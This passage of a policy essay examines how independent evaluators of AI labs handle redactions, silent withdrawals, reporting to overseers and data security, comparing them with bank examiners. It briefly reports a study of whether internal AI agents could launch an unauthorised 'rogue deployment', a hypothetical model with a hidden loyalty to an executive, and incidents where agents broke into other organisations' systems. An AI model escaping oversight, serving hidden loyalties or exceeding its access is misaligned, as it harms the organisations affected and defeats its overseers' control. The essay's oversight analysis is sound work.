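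A redaction right is much weaker than a veto over the whole report. *Clubic*, a French technology site, put the lack of a veto in its headline when METR moved into Anthropic (Boero 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*). But a redaction can still remove the evidence readers need to check a report, as happened with much of METR's November evidence. Reuters' sources also pointed out that the information a lab most wants to protect often shows how risky a model is.

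The right to describe what is missing is therefore valuable. Apollo Research calls it "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. This right also makes OpenAI's attestation rule less restrictive. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can announce that OpenAI declined to confirm what an employee said and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions, so readers would at least know that a question had gone unanswered.

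A stronger safeguard is to have someone who has read the original judge each redaction. METR (2026) did this in March for Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. It had the unredacted text and assessed how much Anthropic had removed and whether it agreed with the company's reasons. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also drew on a version of another Anthropic report that included five passages the public could not read. But if METR disagrees with a redaction, it can only object. An overseer could let an official or a judge decide, and require the company to show what harm publication would cause.

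OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Software security researchers often give a company about 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it, so that criminals don't learn of it first. But a hidden loyalty does harm during the delay. In the test case, the lab should get extra time only if it stops using the model while it looks for a fix, and the government agency that uses the model should hear about the problem immediately.

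The most troubling of the published terms is the restriction on Transluce, which may examine at least one internal model but can publish results only on released ones. The public could therefore read a reassuring report on an older model while Transluce had serious concerns about a newer one already in use inside the company.

### Silent withdrawal from METR's pilot

In a pilot in early 2026, METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

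The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could use in the public version. The companies saw a draft of that version a week before publication and could comment, but they had no right to approve it. This was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements, which had required company approval.

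However, any company could leave without the public finding out if it left before approving the use of its information. This could badly distort the results of a larger exercise. Suppose ten companies join and three have serious faults. If two of those three withdraw silently, the report would cover eight companies, only one of them with a serious fault, and readers would put the rate at 12.5% instead of 30%.

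METR disclosed other compromises. It needed good relations with the companies, so it set a high bar for disputing their redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little to do with its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, whereas bank supervisors use horizontal reviews to compare banks.

The four competitors may have agreed to take part in an untested process only because they could withdraw. METR called for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments. A voluntary scheme could still let labs withdraw but announce every withdrawal, while a statutory scheme would give them no right to withdraw.

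### Who reads the unredacted report

A bank's full examination report goes mainly to its directors, who can dismiss the managers, and to its supervisor, which can issue an order.

At OpenAI, Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This committee can halt the release of a model under terms that OpenAI accepted from the attorneys general of Delaware and California in 2025. That makes it the closest equivalent to a bank supervisor in any of these arrangements. It also sits above the company's executives, so an evaluator could report misconduct by an executive to it. But its members belong to the organisation that controls the company, and Transluce's published terms don't provide for giving the full findings to any public official.

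For METR's November review, Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and much other confidential data. So only METR's reviewers and Anthropic know what the redacted evidence contained. A public agency that wanted to act on the review would first have to get that evidence from one of them.

A simple law could require evaluators to send an unredacted copy of their report to a government overseer on the same day the company receives it, without making anything public. In the test case, the executive could not suppress the finding while the lab argued over trade secrets. The overseer would need staff who could understand the report and a secure place to keep it.

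### Hill's objection

Julie Andersen Hill, a law professor who studies banking, objected to Amodei's comparison when CNBC covered it in September 2026. She argued that evaluators who can't order a company to do anything are not supervisors.

She is right that embedded evaluators have access but no power to act on what they find. A lab can even refuse to give a government body access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported three days before Amodei's essay that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

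Bank examiners rarely issue orders and usually get banks to fix problems without them, but they work for an agency that can lower a bank's rating, block a merger or remove a manager. An evaluator of AI labs has no comparable powers. Silicon Valley Bank was slow to fix the problems its examiners found even though their agency had those powers, so a lab that faces no such threat may well be slower.

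Publishing findings lets other people act on them. If METR reported that a model favoured one of the lab's executives, the government agency in the test case could immediately stop using it. California's attorney general could check whether the lab had made misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids, and the European Commission could open an inquiry. Investors might also question the lab, particularly if it was preparing to sell shares.

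Good information can also change what a company chooses to do. Anthropic corrected its sabotage report after METR questioned it, even though METR could not force it to. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the misalignment incidents of 2026, although nobody had ordered them to. How much public attention contributed is hard to know, since the companies had their own reasons to worry about agents that broke into other organisations' systems.

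Cotra, who works at METR but was not writing on its behalf, doubts that a trusted evaluator's verdict is enough. The science of judging whether an AI system might escape human control is very young, and companies don't make standard claims that an auditor can simply confirm or reject. If the evidence stays private, other researchers can't find mistakes in the evaluator's reasoning or use the evidence to develop better standards. This matters for the reply to Hill, because publication is a much weaker check when readers get a conclusion without the evidence.

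Publication also works poorly when the problem is in a model that only the lab's staff can use. Customers can't put pressure on the company by leaving, and a board that wants to beat its competitors may carry on despite a warning. Hill's objection is therefore strongest for internal models, where outside pressure is weakest and Transluce's agreement also forbids publication. For a released model with many customers, a public report can achieve much of what an order would, if it comes out in time.

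### Protecting what the overseer knows

An organization that collects unredacted reports becomes a target for theft. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that intruders had broken into its email and reached highly sensitive information about the condition of banks. Bloomberg reported that the intruders had been reading messages since 2023 and had access to about 100 accounts and 150,000 emails. The OCC discovered the break-in only in February 2025.

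JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon then cut back the information they sent to the OCC electronically, according to Bloomberg. The banks still had to submit to examination, so they could change how the agency received their records but could not stop it from seeing them. A lab that has admitted evaluators voluntarily could end their access after a similar breach, so evaluators with poor security risk losing access as well as leaking the lab's secrets.

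METR holds confidential information from several competing labs, which makes it an obvious target. It sorts information into six confidentiality levels, gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and avoids naming the lab even in private conversation. Staff log in with phishing-resistant security keys, METR's computers run only approved programs, and experts test its defences at least once a year.

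METR described these measures in February 2026, six months before it disclosed its two security incidents. Only the researchers working on a model can read its transcripts, so someone who steals one account should not be able to read every lab's files. The same policy tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on labs. This protects the companies, but it means the public depends more on METR's official reports to learn of its concerns.

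An AI overseer would be an even more attractive target for attackers than the OCC, because stolen weights would give a thief the model itself, while a stolen examination report might let a trader profit from a bank's troubles. Even if the overseer read most material on the lab's own machines, it would need to take its findings away, and a list of unfixed weaknesses could be nearly as useful to an attacker as a password. That is another reason to set short deadlines for fixing those weaknesses.
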